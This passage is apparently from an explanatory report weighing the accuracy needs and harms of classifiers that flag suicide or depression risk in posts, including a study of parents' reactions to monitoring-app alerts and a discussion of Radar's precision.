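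In both the EU and the US, software intended for diagnosis can count as a medical device, and its maker must then show that it is safe and works. A company that says its software only detects concerning posts can usually avoid those requirements.

### Which uses tolerate which errors

The systems above do very different things with a flag, so they need different kinds of accuracy.

| Use | Harm from a false alarm | Harm from a miss | What the classifier needs |
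|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking a population's mental health | almost none to the individual | almost none to the individual | error rates that stay the same over time and across groups |
| Showing the user a support page | a few seconds of attention | the user has to find help alone | reasonable recall |
| Ranking posts for human review | reviewers' time | nobody reads the post | real cases near the top of the list |
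| Contacting a friend, parent or school | lost trust and exposure of private matters | no one steps in | high precision after human review, and preferably consent |
| Contacting emergency services | a police visit or forced hospitalisation | possibly a death | explicit, recent evidence of imminent danger, checked by a person |

**Population trends** can be accurate even when a classifier misjudges many individuals, as long as its error rates stay the same. Suppose a classifier finds 70% of depressed users and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If 5% of users are depressed, it flags 0.7 × 5% + 0.1 × 95%, or 13.0%. If depression rises to 6%, it flags 13.6%. But if depression stays at 5% and the false-positive rate rises from 10% to 11%, perhaps because a new slang phrase sounds sad, it flags 13.95%, more than when depression actually rose. Words do change meaning in this way, as "isolating" did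 in 2020, so trends need regular checks against surveys.

A platform can accept many false alarms when it uses a prediction only to show a support page, as long as only the user sees the page and the platform doesn't store the reason for showing it. If false alarms do so little harm, the platform may not need to infer anything about anyone. It could show the page to everyone who searches for certain terms or visits certain forums. The same inference becomes much more harmful if the platform also uses the label to choose advertisements.

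Ranking posts for review doesn't depend on a single cut-off, so it suits models that order cases well but give unreliable probabilities. The number of posts reviewers can read limits this approach.

**Contacting someone else** needs the strongest evidence because it can't be undone. A parent may learn that a child is gay, or police may arrive at the home of someone who was joking. The choice of contact matters as much as the classifier. Alerting a friend the user has nominated is less risky than alerting an unknown follower.

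### When the alternative is no help

The best argument for acting on imperfect flags is that many people at risk would otherwise get no help. Facebook built its system partly because friends often didn't report worrying posts, or reported them too late. Parents may also be unaware. *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that 35% to 43% of young people who had self-harmed or had suicidal thoughts never told their parents.

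Burke and colleagues surveyed 217 American parents shortly after a monitoring app had alerted them to a possible suicide risk. For 32%, the alert was the first they had heard that their child might be at risk. About 72% said the alert had made them closer to their child. Common responses to the alert included telling the child they loved them and asking to hear more.

These results show that an alert can start a useful conversation, but not how often alerts are right. The company doesn't disclose how its software works, and no independent researchers have validated the alerts. Burke and colleagues also excluded parents who felt no concern after reading the alert, first in the screening survey and then by removing 73 of the 290 who completed most of the main survey. The children didn't take part, so nobody knows whether they also felt closer to their parents.

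At its reported precision, Radar did more good than harm only if the benefit of one genuine alert outweighed the harm of 24 mistaken ones. In Lawrence, the benefit had to outweigh the harm of about two. Two unnecessary talks with a school counsellor seem acceptable if one student in danger is found, but two unnecessary forced hospitalisations are much harder to justify. A school could reasonably use an alert to arrange a talk with a counsellor but refuse to use the same alert as grounds for forced hospitalisation.

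The argument is weaker where people already have some help. Twitter users, for example, were supporting one another, and Radar threatened that support. Asking for consent first, as OpenAI does, avoids much of that risk. But people have to sign up before a crisis, and those with nobody to nominate, who may need help most, can't use the feature.
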